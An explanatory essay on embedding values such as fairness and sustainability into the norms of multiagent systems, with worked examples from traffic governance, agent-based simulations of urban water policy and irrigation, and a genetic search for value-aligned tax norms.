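# Building Values into the Rules of a Multiagent System, and Whether This Shows the System Can Be Trusted

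## Values, norms and trust in systems of many agents

A multiagent system is a set of programs, sometimes joined by people, that act under shared rules. Each program or person is an agent, which means it decides for itself what to attempt. Examples include ride-hailing platforms, online marketplaces and the software that a large hospital uses to coordinate outpatient care. Computer scientists have long studied how explicit rules can coordinate such agents, and some ask whether designers can use the rules to serve values such as fairness, safety or sustainability. The designers' task resembles that of a government, which cannot make each citizen's choices and so influences them through taxes, subsidies, bans and information.

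Noriega and Plaza, in *Four Settings and a Proposal*, imagine a coordination system that governs city traffic, with some vehicles driven by people and others driving themselves. Each driver or self-driving car counts as an agent, but traffic lights and road sensors don't because they pursue no goals. Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, call such passive resources artefacts. In the idealised version, everything happens online and every action reaches the system as a message through its interface, so the operator controls who enters and what each participant can do once inside. An operator would have less control over real streets, which pedestrians can enter without logging in, and Noriega and Plaza acknowledge that many AI systems lack these idealised features.

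A stakeholder is anyone who owns, builds, uses or is affected by the system. The city, as owner, wants it to be safe, sustainable, cheap and popular. Residents want safe streets and traffic that flows. Car manufacturers want rules that are easy to follow and that favour self-driving cars over ordinary ones. Safety will probably remain a goal after any negotiation among these parties, though Noriega and Plaza expect it to mean different things to different users.

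### Two places to put a value

Noriega and Plaza, in *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values*, identify two places where a designer can put a value. The first is the decision-making of an artificial agent. For example, a manufacturer could program a car to give way to cyclists, train it to do so, or equip it to reason about the harm that each manoeuvre risks. The second is governance mechanisms, which are devices outside the agents that coordinate what all of them, human and artificial, do together. For example, a city can enable or block particular actions, set rules, supply information that drivers may use, and send in agents of its own, such as traffic wardens.

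Building values into the rules matters most to an operator who cannot build them into the agents. The city makes none of the cars and cannot read their software or the minds of the human drivers. Noriega and Plaza explicitly assume that the participants' decision-making is opaque to the system. Kampik and colleagues describe the same situation on the web, where agents come from different developers and cannot be centrally controlled. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, in *Regulated MAS*, add that the agents may be malicious or incompetent, may come and go at will, and may have conflicting goals. The operator can ask manufacturers for well-behaved cars, and can perhaps certify some of them, but it can write only the rules.

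*Institutional AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for governing AI agents, starts from the same point. It concludes from two decades of research on multiagent systems with explicit norms that autonomous agents coordinate effectively only under institutional structures that work independently of how each agent is built.

### Values, norms and institutions

A value is a general standard by which people judge outcomes or actions better or worse. Most work on values in multiagent systems borrows its account of them from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs tied to feeling that refer to desirable goals, apply across situations, and serve as standards for judging actions, policies and people. Each person ranks values by importance, and their relative importance guides action. He distinguishes ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism,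 achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. These form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict, so an act that serves power tends to work against universalism. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports findings from 82 countries that individuals differ substantially in their priorities, while the average rankings of most societal groups are surprisingly similar.

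Noriega and Plaza quote Schwartz's definition of values in full, including its mention of feelings, but none of the working assumptions they derive from it mentions feelings. They assume that values motivate goals, determine which states of the world are preferable, depend on context, can conflict, and form a hierarchy. Leaving feelings out is sensible, since a traffic system has none, but it means that the values "in" the rules are always somebody's values, which the designers have translated into a form that a computer can handle. Osman and d'Inverno (2023), in *Human Values in Multi-Agent Systems*, give an example from a system they built for a mutual-aid community, where fairness means that no member asks for significantly more help than he or she has volunteered. A program can check this if the rule is made exact, for instance by requiring that a member's requests never exceed 125 per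 cent of the help given. But the rule may not capture all that the members mean by fairness, since a chronically ill member who needs much more help than she can give would fail the test.

A norm is narrower than a value. It is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits some action by agents, with or without a penalty. "Keep people safe" expresses a value, and a speed limit is a norm that may serve it. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues reserve the word "regulation" for norms that have a social origin and govern dealings among participants, so a private resolve never to mislead one's friends is a norm but not a regulation. An incentive leaves every option open but changes how rewarding the options are, as when a city subsidises shared rides. An instrument is any single measure that serves a value, such as a ban, a fine or a subsidy. The water-policy case below follows the procedure that leads from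 a value to its instruments.

Kampik and colleagues define an institution as a coherent set of norms that its makers create and evaluate as a unit. A list of norms does nothing by itself, so a fuller definition is more useful for the cases. Under this definition, an institution is a lasting set of norms together with the means of applying, enforcing and changing them. For example, the traffic code is an institution when taken together with its courts, cameras, licensing office and amendment procedure, but not on its own.

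### Impossible or merely punishable

Designers can enforce a norm by regimentation, which makes the forbidden action impossible, or by leaving the action possible and attaching a sanction to it, such as a fine or exclusion. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, who credit the distinction to Jones and Sergot, illustrate it with a bank. The bank's software can guarantee that no account is ever overdrawn, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than he has. A system can regiment what happens inside its own computations but can only regulate what happens outside them through sanctions. In the traffic example, an automatic gate keeps unlicensed vehicles out of a restricted zone, but no gate can prevent a driver from following the car ahead too closely.

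Regimentation appeals to anyone who wants assurance because it works whatever the agents' motives are. But Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2019), in *Norm emergence in multiagent systems*, report Bench-Capon and Modgil's argument that a regimented system does not really operate through norms, and the complaint of others that it takes away the agents' autonomy. Regimentation also prevents reasonable violations, such as a car crossing a solid white line to avoid a child. Morris-Martin and colleagues describe work by Gasparini and colleagues in which an agent breaks a minor norm now to avoid breaking a more serious one later.

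Sanctions work only through the agents' own decisions, so their effect depends on the kind of agent. Kampik and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Agents that are unaware of norms must be restrained by outside controls. Norm-aware agents weigh a norm against their goals, the penalty and the likelihood of enforcement. Value-aware agents can also take part in making and revising norms by considering the values those norms support. Suppose a norm-aware delivery van that cares only about money saves 10 euros by cutting through a closed street, and the fine is 60 euros. If cameras catch one offender in ten, the expected fine is 6 euros and the van takes the short cut. If they catch one in five, the expected fine is 12 euros and it stays out. Such an agent complies when *g* < *p* × *f*, where *g* is the gain from the violation, *p* the chance of detection and *f* the fine. The city may know *f*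 exactly and *p* roughly, but it cannot see *g* because the agent is opaque. More cameras would raise *p*, but they cost money. Morris-Martin and colleagues cite a hypothesis of Balke and colleagues that beyond some point enforcement costs more than it is worth.

### Conventions that nobody laid down

Order among agents can arise without an authority. Drivers in many places flash their headlights to let another car go first, though no law requires it. Researchers distinguish top-down norms, which an authority imposes, from bottom-up or emergent norms, which spread through the population. Morris-Martin and colleagues use "norm" for any behaviour that is common in a society, and *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards* (2022) observes that the literature often uses "norm" and "convention" interchangeably where no obligation or punishment is involved. Here, "norm" means a rule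 that someone lays down, and "convention" means a pattern that emerges. Kampik and colleagues report that most studies count a pattern as having emerged once 90 per cent of the agents follow it.

Conventions also arise among language-model agents without anyone programming them to agree. In experiments with decentralised populations, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, saw conventions spread until every agent had adopted them. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Institutional AI* that effective coordination needs explicit institutions, at least if that claim is taken literally. Two other findings are more relevant to values. Strong collective biases appeared even when the agents showed none individually, and a committed minority of adversarial agents could impose a different convention on the larger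 population.

If bias can arise from interaction alone, then inspecting every car in the city separately would not show how the traffic as a whole will behave. This is a reason to govern the interaction even if the agents are transparent. But the finding is also a warning for whoever writes the rules, because the agents will be forming habits of their own, and a widespread habit can be a bad one. Morris-Martin and colleagues mention extortion rackets in places the Mafia controls, where paying is the norm. Designers also cannot foresee everything that will happen in an open system that never shuts down, as Kampik and colleagues point out, so an institution without a procedure for revising its norms will gradually stop serving the values it was meant to serve.

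### From "provably" to measurably aligned

The general difficulty is called the value alignment problem. In an essay for the online magazine Edge, which Noriega and Plaza date to 2014, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called for "intelligence that is provably aligned with human values". He argues that a machine can be superb at maximising its utility function (the formula that scores outcomes for it) and still make bad decisions if that formula is a poor match for what people care about. He complains that AI research has treated the formula as given from outside and as somebody else's responsibility. He names self-driving cars among the machines that will need to share much of the human value system. As one remedy, he suggests that machines infer what people want by watching what they do, though he concedes that people are inconsistent and weak-willed and that their values vary from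 region to region.

Russell's remedy is built into the agent. Noriega and Plaza apply his problem to the whole system and relax the word "provably", asking only for an objective way to determine to what degree a system is aligned with a stated value. They assume that one can observe the system's state and tell from it how well the system satisfies the value. For traffic safety, the relevant facts might be the number and severity of accidents. A formula can then score each state, and anyone with the data can check the score.

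This concession is large and probably unavoidable. A proof about a system of opaque agents has to hold whatever the agents decide, so it can cover only properties that the rules guarantee by themselves, such as that no unlicensed vehicle passes the gate. Most of a city's goals for its traffic depend on what drivers choose to do, and those can only be checked by simulation or observation. Measurement gives a degree of alignment under the conditions tested, and it is objective only relative to the indicator. For example, if cyclists become so frightened that they stop cycling, accidents fall and the safety score improves.

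### Trust and trustworthiness

Everyday speech runs trust and trustworthiness together. Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, separate them. Trustworthiness is a property of the one who receives trust, and trust is an attitude of the one who gives it. They write

*T*(*x*, *y*) = *B*ₓ(*TW*ᵧ),

which says that the trust of *x* in *y* is the belief that *x* holds about *y*'s trustworthiness. Trust is appropriate, or warranted, when the belief matches the fact. A passenger who lets an unskilled driver take the wheel trusts too much and may end up in a crash; one who refuses a perfectly good driver trusts too little and has to walk. Both trust and trustworthiness concern a particular task in particular conditions, so it makes little sense to call a car trustworthy without saying at what, and in what weather.

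Advertising can make people trust a system more without making it more trustworthy, so a survey in which residents say they trust the traffic system is no evidence that it deserves their trust.

*Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) distinguishes trust at the individual level from trust at the system level. At the individual level, an agent forms beliefs about a partner's honesty from its own dealings with that partner or from the partner's reputation. This fails when agents can change identity, since a seller can deliver shoddy goods, leave with the money and return under a new name. At the system level, the rules of the encounter force the participants to be trustworthy. In an open auction with rising bids, for example, the bidders can rely on the auctioneer not to tamper with the bids, because everyone hears them. But the auctioneer cannot rely on the same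 rules to reveal what the goods are worth to the bidders, since each bidder does best to bid only slightly above the last offer.

Ramchurn and colleagues regard a system's rules and the judgement of individual agents as complementary, because rules cannot always ensure honesty without making the system somewhat less efficient, and judgement of individuals cannot always handle the uncertainty of an open system. *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* likewise treats incentives, monitoring and reputation as controls that can make agents more confident in first encounters, when they have little other evidence to rely on.

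Even system-level trust in this sense is mostly a concern for participants, who want to know whether they can deal safely with one another. A resident who never drives wants to know instead whether the traffic system as a whole will let ambulances through, or whether it will send all the diverted lorries down her street. The standard components of human trustworthiness, which Centeio Jorge and colleagues take from organisational research, are ability, benevolence and integrity. Benevolence has no obvious counterpart in a body of rules. The closest is perhaps whose interests the rules serve.

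Osman and d'Inverno observe that existing methods measure the alignment of a multiagent system by the alignment of its norms. The system counts as aligned with a set of values if its norms lead to outcomes that fit those values better. They also find it hard to see how people will trust AI systems to act on human values until researchers can say concretely what those values mean. Suppose a city has stated its values, written them into the rules, and measured an improvement. Does knowing this give the resident good reason to rely on the system?

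## A city's water policy: from values to incentives and regulations

Noriega and Plaza (2022), in *The Use of Agent-based Simulation of Public Policy Design*, treat public policy design as a form of the value alignment problem. Their case is household water use in a medium-sized city, where a utility company supplies the water and the city government makes sure that the company follows the policy.

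A policy, as they define it, is an intervention that aims to improve the state of affairs. To design one, a policy-maker chooses ends and means, then checks whether the means lead to the ends. Values determine what counts as an improvement, which means are appropriate, and whether the people concerned are satisfied. Households also act on their own values, so predicting a policy's effect requires modeling those values too.

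A city cannot try ten tariffs on its residents and keep the best one, so Noriega and Plaza propose testing them on a simulated population first. In an agent-based simulation, a program represents each household separately and works out what that household would do over time. The city's total water use is the sum of the households' use.

### The simulated city

The program contains two models of the city. The physical model holds facts of nature and technology: how much water the city has, how many households there are and what they are like, what it costs to treat a ton of water, how many litres a shower takes, and how much a low-water toilet costs and saves. The governance model holds human arrangements, such as how the utility calculates and presents its bills, the standards for water quality, the subsidies for new appliances and the terms of the utility's contract. The council can vote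 to change the billing formula, but it can't change the flow of an ordinary shower head. Noriega and Plaza explain in their later account of the same case that an action in the simulation has an effect only if it complies with the governance model and the physical model covers its consequences.

Each household has two profiles. One records facts such as its size, ages and income, which the modellers can take from a census. The other records its values and their order of priority, for which Noriega and Plaza suggest a standard list such as Schwartz's. A household acts only when it has the opportunity, capability and motivation to do so. For example, a household has the opportunity to replace its old toilet with one that uses less water if such toilets are on sale and the old one is still in place. It has the capability if it can pay for the replacement and its lease allows the work. It has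 the motivation if the change serves its values, perhaps because it wants a smaller bill or a healthier river.

This rule helps a policy-maker see where an instrument could have an effect. A subsidy helps a household that wants the new toilet but cannot afford it, and does little for one that has the money but does not care. A campaign might persuade the second household, but it does not help the first.

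### Turning sustainability into a target

Noriega and Plaza describe turning values into a working policy as a three-stage cycle of choosing the values, interpreting them and assessing the result.

The first stage produces only a list of named values. For urban water, these are likely to include sustainability, healthiness, security, fairness and efficiency. The stakeholders include households, the utility, the politicians who promote the policy and the administration that will run it, as well as farmers, industry, climate groups and banks. Noriega and Plaza accept that a project may have to end at this stage if the stakeholders cannot agree on the names and their order.

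Interpretation turns the name into something measurable. Here the goal is to reduce each resident's annual water consumption to a certain volume. This goal is consensual, meaning it is part of the policy whatever any single household thinks of it. The city then needs a threshold for success, which Noriega and Plaza call an aspiration level. Their example is a 15 per cent cut in domestic water use over five years.

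The goal is set in litres per person, while the threshold refers to domestic use, which could also mean the city's total. If the population grows by 2.5 per cent a year, it will be about 13 per cent larger after five years, so a 15 per cent cut per person lowers the total by less than 4 per cent (0.85 × 1.131 = 0.96). The reservoir's level depends on the total, but a resident who wants to know whether she is doing her share will look at the figure per person. Both are reasonable readings of sustainability, and the choice between them can decide whether the policy counts as a success.

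Some goals do not suit a sliding scale. For these, Noriega and Plaza let the designer express a value as a critical state, a condition that must always hold or must never occur. For traffic, they suggest that gridlock must never happen. A water authority could similarly require that no home ever lose its basic supply.

### Choosing the instruments

The city reaches its goal only through what households do, so it must next identify the actions that affect the indicator and encourage or discourage them. For example, it can promote the installation of water-saving devices by setting sanitation standards for new housing, subsidising the refitting of older homes and running a campaign. It can also introduce a progressive tariff, under which the price per litre rises as a household uses more.

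These measures fall under the kinds of governance mechanism introduced in the traffic example. Some enable or prevent actions. A building standard is a norm for the builder, but it works more like regimentation for the family that later moves in, because the home has no wasteful toilet to use. The tariff and the subsidy are norms that change what an action costs. A campaign and a bill that is easier to read both supply information. Finally, the institution can deploy its own agents, such as inspectors who visit new buildings. In *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues recognise only the first three as basic kinds and regard the institution's own agents as one way of putting them into effect. That view seems tidier for water, since inspectors need a building standard to check against.

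For each instrument, the designers record which indicators it affects, which of its settings are worth testing, and its most important good and bad effects. For a progressive tariff, the settings are the usage levels at which the price rises and the size of each rise. Such a tariff can promote sustainability but work against fairness. If the utility counts litres per household rather than per person, a family of six reaches the higher prices long before a single person does, even if everyone in the family is careful. Since almost every action affects several goals, Noriega and colleagues advise designers to rank the goals and begin with the actions that matter most for the highest ones. Otherwise the list of possible instruments grows too long to handle.

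### Scoring the outcome

To assess a result, the designers need a value function for each value, a formula that scores how well a state of the system serves that value. Suppose the city scores sustainability from 0 to 1, with 0 for no cut in water use, 0.5 for the 15 per cent cut it aspires to, and 1 for a cut of 30 per cent or more. A cut of 27 per cent would then score 0.9. The city would score healthiness and fairness on similar scales, again with 0.5 for the level it aspires to.

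The city now has three scores and wants one verdict. The obvious method is to weight each value by its importance and add up. Let the weights be 0.5 for sustainability, 0.3 for healthiness and 0.2 for fairness, and let a steep tariff achieve scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The total is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.73.

The steep tariff's total is well above 0.5, so a reader who sees only the total can't tell that the policy has failed on fairness. A milder package that scores 0.7 on all three values has a lower total, 0.70, so a city that goes by the total will choose the steep tariff.

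Noriega and Plaza allow such compensation in their illustration. They call a state "effectively aligned" even though two less important values fall short of their aspiration levels, because the other values make up for the shortfall. A city could instead require every value to reach its aspiration level, in which case the milder package passes and the steep tariff does not. But one minor value could then block a policy that does very well on everything else. As a middle option, the city can use critical states to set absolute conditions for the few things it will not compromise on, and let the remaining values compensate for one another.

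No formula determines which of these methods is right. Noriega and Plaza list the commensurability of values (whether one can measure them on a common scale) as an open research question. In the earlier paper *Using Agent-Based Simulation to understand the role of values in policy-making*, Perello-Moragues and Noriega assume that one cannot compare values directly, and they do not commit to any way of adding them up. Noriega and colleagues leave the method to the stakeholders of each system. This division of labour is sensible, but two cities with identical water use could then reach opposite verdicts about their policies.

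### Effectiveness, adequacy and acceptability

Noriega and Plaza propose three ways to assess a policy. Effectiveness is how far the policy achieves the agreed goals, and the weighted total above is one way to compute it. Adequacy concerns the costs and side effects of the instruments used to reach those goals. Acceptability is how well the policy fits the values of each stakeholder, including the households that live under it.

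Two packages could both reach the 15 per cent cut. One might rely on a steep tariff, which costs the treasury little but burdens large, poor families. The other might rely on subsidies, which spare those families but cost the city several million euros. The packages are equally effective, so the choice between them depends on adequacy. Judging them by acceptability may lead to a different choice, since households with lawns may detest the tariff, and the utility may dislike both packages because it sells less water under either.

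Acceptability measures whether people approve of a policy, and they can approve of a bad one. In the traffic example, Noriega and Plaza include the mayor's prospects of re-election among the relevant questions. This is reasonable because a policy the public will not tolerate is of little use, but a high acceptability score may only mean that the people the policy burdens are few or have not noticed.

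The simulation combines these assessments in a testing cycle. The designers fix the starting conditions, choose a package of instruments, run the program and score the outcome, then change something and run it again. They can vary the tariff or swap one instrument for another, but also vary the values, the indicators or the method of adding up the scores. An analyst can use this freedom to check whether a recommendation holds under a different formula, though a less honest one can use it to look for a formula that favours the policy he has already chosen.

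The danger is real because simulations are also used to persuade. Noriega and Plaza describe both an exploratory use and a rhetorical one, in which stakeholders use the model to reach agreement on a policy. In *On three ethical aspects involved in using agent-based social simulation for policy-making*, Perello-Moragues, Noriega and colleagues warn that officials may treat a model as a black box, ignore its assumptions, and in the worst case hand their own responsibility over to it. One test they suggest is whether the model is robust enough for its users to defend its results at a public hearing.

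### What the method assumes about an online system

Noriega and Plaza hold that the ideas from the water case apply directly to online systems that coordinate autonomous agents. Noriega and colleagues set out the conditions for what they call online institutions, in which they include Uber and Amazon. One condition, as in the idealised traffic system, is that everything the participants do passes through the system's interface. Another is that the institution's state at any moment is a finite set of observable facts, which changes only when the institution recognises an action or an event.

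They argue from these conditions that alignment can be measured. Values rank some states above others. If every state is a finite list of facts, the designers can pick out the states that a value ranks higher, adopt them as goals, and compute from the facts how far the system has come towards each goal. The designers then combine these scores into a single score for the value.

The argument shows that some formula can represent a given ranking of states, but not that the designers' formula represents the ranking people actually hold. Noriega and Plaza consider how to validate an interpretation an open question. A formula also cannot account for facts that the system never records. If residents object to smart meters because the readings reveal when they are away from home, their loss of privacy will not appear in a state that consists of litres and euros.

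The last condition is that the stakeholders can reach consensus on the values, the goals, the formulas for scoring and combining them, and the impact of the instruments. This would be hard for a utility, a council and a few hundred thousand households. Unlike the others, the impact of the instruments is a matter of fact, so the stakeholders can all agree on it and be wrong. They might expect a subsidy to reduce water use when it would not, which is a good reason to run simulations or trials first.

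A simulated city meets the first two conditions because its programmers build it that way. A real water meter counts litres but doesn't show whether a family took shorter showers or went on holiday. Noriega and colleagues say they offer only a method for designing particular systems, not a general solution to the value alignment problem.

### Three futures for Barcelona

The 2022 paper on water policy reports no simulation results, and Noriega and Plaza call their account of the process a "shallow description" to which designers would have to add detail for a particular policy. Perello-Moragues, Poch and colleagues (2021) give some idea of what this would involve in *Modelling Domestic Water Use in Metropolitan Areas Using Socio-Cognitive Agents*. They started with 300 simulated households, took the households' sizes and incomes from Spanish and Catalan statistics, and simulated 15 years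 in monthly steps. They ran each of three scenarios 30 times.

The households have one of four value profiles. "Clients" want to save money and prefer new appliances to new habits. "Techno-solutionists" also want to save money and consider only appliances, though they may copy a neighbour's habits. "Committed" households want to save water through appliances or habits, and "environmentalists" want to save it through habits alone. Every month each household uses water and receives a bill. It may then consider a change, such as a 20-euro shower head that halves the flow, and it adopts the change if it has enough motivation and ability and something triggers the decision. Households also imitate others like themselves. The modellers took the incomes from data but assumed the mix of values, giving each profile a quarter of the initial population.

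The policy charges heavy users a higher tariff and sets water-saving requirements for new households. In the baseline scenario, present trends continue. In the second, the newcomers are environmentalists in small households with efficient fittings, and water fees triple. In the third, the newcomers live in households of five or six, and fees fall by half. The results after 15 years were as follows.

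| Scenario | Average use (litres per person per day) | Residents | Total demand (m³ per month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 128 | 1,090 | 3,860 |
| Small, green households; fees tripled | 110 | 965 | 3,080 |
| Large households; fees halved | 116 | 1,450 | 4,590 |

Use per person declined over time in all three scenarios, while total demand ended higher than it began. The city of large households did better than the baseline on use per person but worse on total demand. Use per person can also be calculated in two ways. The table gives the average of each household's use per person. When Perello-Moragues and colleagues instead divided total demand by total population, the figure for the city of large households dropped from 116 to 106 litres, so whether that city met a target of 110 litres would depend on the method.

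The design does not show that the tripled fees caused the low demand in the second scenario, because household size, fittings and values changed along with the fees. Average use also ended below the baseline in the scenario where fees fell by half. Gardens provide somewhat better evidence about price. The share of garden owners who switched to plants that need little water was 90 per cent in the baseline, 100 per cent with tripled fees and 70 per cent with halved fees, and the modellers attribute the difference to the bills. Imitation also affected demand. When the modellers switched imitation off in the baseline, average use ended at about 140 litres. Vidal Lamolla, Molinos Senante, Noriega and colleagues later simulated 125 scenarios in *Assessing urban water demand-side management policies before their implementation*, combining different tariffs with nudges, which are measures that influence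 behaviour without changing the price. That many combinations make it easier to separate the effect of a tariff from the effects of other factors.

The Barcelona simulation gives households values but does not score the policy against any. Perello-Moragues and colleagues leave scoring, aggregation and indicators of value to future work. Still, some of their output could serve as a measure of fairness. Most households spent less than 3 per cent of their budget on water, but every scenario produced some that spent between 5 and 10 per cent or more. Many of these households lived in flats, had an annual income between 3,000 and 9,000 euros, and did not use much water.

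In their paper on ethics, Perello-Moragues and colleagues propose indicators of social justice that include the share of income that goes on utilities, the number of people without basic access to water, and the proportion of households that use less than 100 litres per person per day. Flats in the second scenario ended up using around 100 litres on average. This is the study's best result for sustainability, but many of the same flats may count as cases for concern on the last of these indicators. An analyst who looked only at litres could not tell a household that saves water out of conviction from one that cannot afford more.

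The results also depend on how well the simulated households resemble real ones. Noriega and Plaza expect a policy simulator to make good predictions, but the Barcelona modellers consider prediction practically impossible for systems as complex as societies. They intend their simulation to clarify how such a system behaves under different conditions. On that view, it can help a city discover side effects and discard bad ideas, but it cannot assure residents that the policy will work.

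### Farmers who share a river

One simulation does measure values, though on a smaller scale. Perello-Moragues and Noriega built what they call a toy model of farmers who irrigate from the same river, and ran it for 30 simulated years. Two political factions propose rival policies. The first faction values productivity and wealth, so it allows each farmer 10,000 cubic metres of water per hectare a year, lets farms expand, and judges success by how much money the farmers have on average. The second values conservation and fairness, so it allows only 1,000 cubic metres, forbids expansion, and judges success by the flow of the river.

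When half the farmers were "productivist" and half "environmentalist", each policy did well by its own standard. Money grew faster under the first policy, but the river repeatedly fell below the recommended level. Under the second, the river fared better and the farmers' wealth varied less. The smaller variation is relevant to the second faction's claim to fairness, but its main metric covers only the river, so here too a value can be part of a stated policy without being measured.

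Perello-Moragues and Noriega also measured acceptance as the percentage of farmers who were "happy" by their own values. Under the first policy, nearly half the farmers were happy when all of them were environmentalists. The generous limit did no harm in that case, because environmentalists with enough money voluntarily take only half the water they need. Once productivists joined them, farms grew, the river shrank and the environmentalists became unhappy. A population of only productivists was happier under loose limits but never completely happy, because everyone expanded until there wasn't enough water for all of them.

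The same rules therefore produced different results depending on who lived under them. This causes no difficulty in the toy model, because the modellers chose the farmers' values. The operator of a real system has to guess those values, and the accuracy of any measure of alignment from a simulation depends on that guess.

Neither simulation carries out the whole procedure, which includes a value function for each value, a combined score and all three assessments. Perello-Moragues and Noriega kept their two metrics separate. They varied the water limit, plotted the river's flow and the farmers' money for each setting, and suggested that the factions could use the curves to negotiate a compromise. A computer can search for the best setting by itself when there is a single value and a formula to score it. The designers of a simulated tax system have tried this.

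## A taxed society: searching for the norms that best serve a value

In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) let a computer choose the settings of the rules. The designers describe the possible states of a system, write norms with adjustable numbers, and express each value as a formula. The computer then searches for the numbers that give the formula its highest expected result. The example is a small society that collects taxes and pays them back. They call it a toy and do not claim that it resembles a real tax code. Unlike the water simulations, this study combines the scores for different values and checks how the norms that are best for one value affect another.

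### The society and its four norms

The society has 200 agents. Each starts with a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. In every round the program ranks the agents by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40, from the poorest (group 1) to the richest (group 5). Ten agents are evaders, who try to skip their taxes in every round, and the other 190 always pay.

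Four norms govern what happens in a round:

- The collection norm sets a tax rate for each group, as a share of its members' current wealth.
- The redistribution norm sets the share of the common fund that goes back to each group, whose members split it equally. The fund earns 5 per cent before the payout, and the five shares must add up to 100 per cent. Evaders receive their part like everyone else.
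- The detection norm sets the probability of catching an evader in any one round. Montes and Sierra cap it at one half, because real tax authorities struggle to find evaders.
- The fine norm sets what a caught evader pays on top of the evaded tax. No agent can go into debt, so an evader who owes more than it has loses everything.

The norms have 12 adjustable numbers: five tax rates, five shares, a detection rate and a fine. The tax is in effect regimented, in the sense introduced earlier, for the 190 agents who cannot evade it, while the evaders face only a chance of punishment.

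### Scoring a set of norms

The same norms can lead to different results, since chance decides who starts rich and which evaders the authority catches. Montes and Sierra therefore define the alignment score of a set of norms *N* with a value *v* as an expected value:

*Algn*(*N*, *v*) = *E*[*f*ᵥ(*s*)],

where *s* is the final state of a run under those norms, and *f*ᵥ is the value function, which gives every state a score from −1 (strongly opposed to the value) to 1 (strongly in its favour). They estimate the expected value by simulating 500 runs of ten rounds each and averaging the scores of the final states.

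For equality, they use the Gini index, a standard measure of economic inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person in a very large population has everything. With *n* agents and mean wealth *m*, it is

*G* = (sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| over all *i* and *j*) / (2*n*²*m*),

and the equality score is 1 − 2*G*. Suppose there are only two agents, with 25 and 75. The gap between them is 50, and the sum counts it in both directions, so *G* = 100 / (2 × 4 × 50) = 0.25 and the score is 0.5. In the society of 200, the average gap between two agents at the start is about 33 and the mean wealth about 50. This gives a Gini index of one third and an equality score of about 0.33 before any tax.

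Fairness means that evaders should suffer for evading. If *P* is the share of evaders who end up in the poorest group, the fairness score is 2*P* − 1. A score of 1 means that all ten evaders are in that group. Since the poorest group holds a fifth of the population, evaders scattered at random would score about −0.6. The score does not measure what happens to the 190 agents who pay.

Montes and Sierra score both values together by multiplying the two scores. If both scores are negative, they make the product negative, because otherwise a society that failed on both values would receive a positive score. With multiplication, a high score on one value makes up less for a low score on the other than it does with the weighted sum in the water example. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2, for instance, have an average of 0.55 but a product of only 0.18.

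### A genetic search

Montes and Sierra search for the best norms with a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates breeding, because 12 numbers have too many combinations to try them all and no simple equation relates the numbers to the score. The algorithm starts with 100 random sets of norms and estimates the score of each. To choose a parent, it draws two sets at random and keeps the better one. It then blends the numbers of two parents into new sets, adjusting them so that the redistribution shares still add up to 100 per cent. The new sets replace the old ones, except that the algorithm keeps the five best old sets in place of the five worst new ones. One generation requires 100 × 500 × 10 = 500,000 simulated rounds.

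The search ends when a set of norms scores above 0.9, when 50 generations pass without improvement, or after 500 generations. The "optimal" norms for equality and for fairness both scored above 0.9, so the search stopped there, and better norms may exist.

| Value | Tax rates, poorest to richest group (%) | Shares of the fund, poorest to richest group (%) | Detection (%) | Fine (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
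| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44 | 61 | 0.95 |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45 | 56 | 0.93 |
| Both | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31 | 77 | 0.66 |

### Equal, and kind to evaders

Under the equality norms, everyone pays a similar rate, so the rich pay much more in absolute terms, and everyone gets back a similar amount. After ten rounds, the Gini index has fallen from about 0.33 to 0.025. Montes and Sierra explain the moderate rates as a compromise, since moving too much money in one round would make the rich and the poor swap places.

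But in the plotted run, most of the evaders end up as the richest agents in the society. Nearly everyone else has about the same wealth, so an evader who avoids one or two payments while still collecting its share soon stands out. In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, the first version of the study, Montes and Sierra (2021) concede that this outcome "clearly goes against our sense of what a fair tax code should produce" and that their fairness formula does not capture it. The formula treats an evader in the second-poorest group the same as one who is the richest agent of all, because neither is in group 1.

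The equality norms score −0.28 on fairness, meaning that on average 36 per cent of the evaders finish in the poorest group. Chance would put only 20 per cent there, so the result seems odd if most evaders get rich. A likely explanation is the timing of the fines. The authority catches 44 per cent of evaders in any one round, and an agent that has just paid its tax and a large fine drops below the rest of the population, whose wealth is nearly equal. The 56 per cent who escape that round stay at the top. Almost none avoid detection for all ten rounds (0.56¹⁰ is about 0.3 per cent), so an evader's final rank depends heavily on whether the authority caught it near the end.

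### Fair, at the expense of the honest poor

The fairness norms put about 96 per cent of evaders in the poorest group. The detection rate and fine are much like those of the equality norms, so harsher punishment cannot be the reason. Montes and Sierra attribute the result to the taxes and payouts. The norms heavily tax the upper groups, which undetected evaders tend to reach, and give most of the money to the middle, where most agents are honest. The poorest group pays almost nothing but also receives almost nothing, so evaders who land there cannot leave.

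The limit on debt probably matters too. An evader caught in group 4 or 5 owes about 70 per cent of its wealth in tax, plus the fine, and the total is more than it has. It loses everything, falls to group 1, and then receives only its share of the 2 per cent of the fund that goes to that group.

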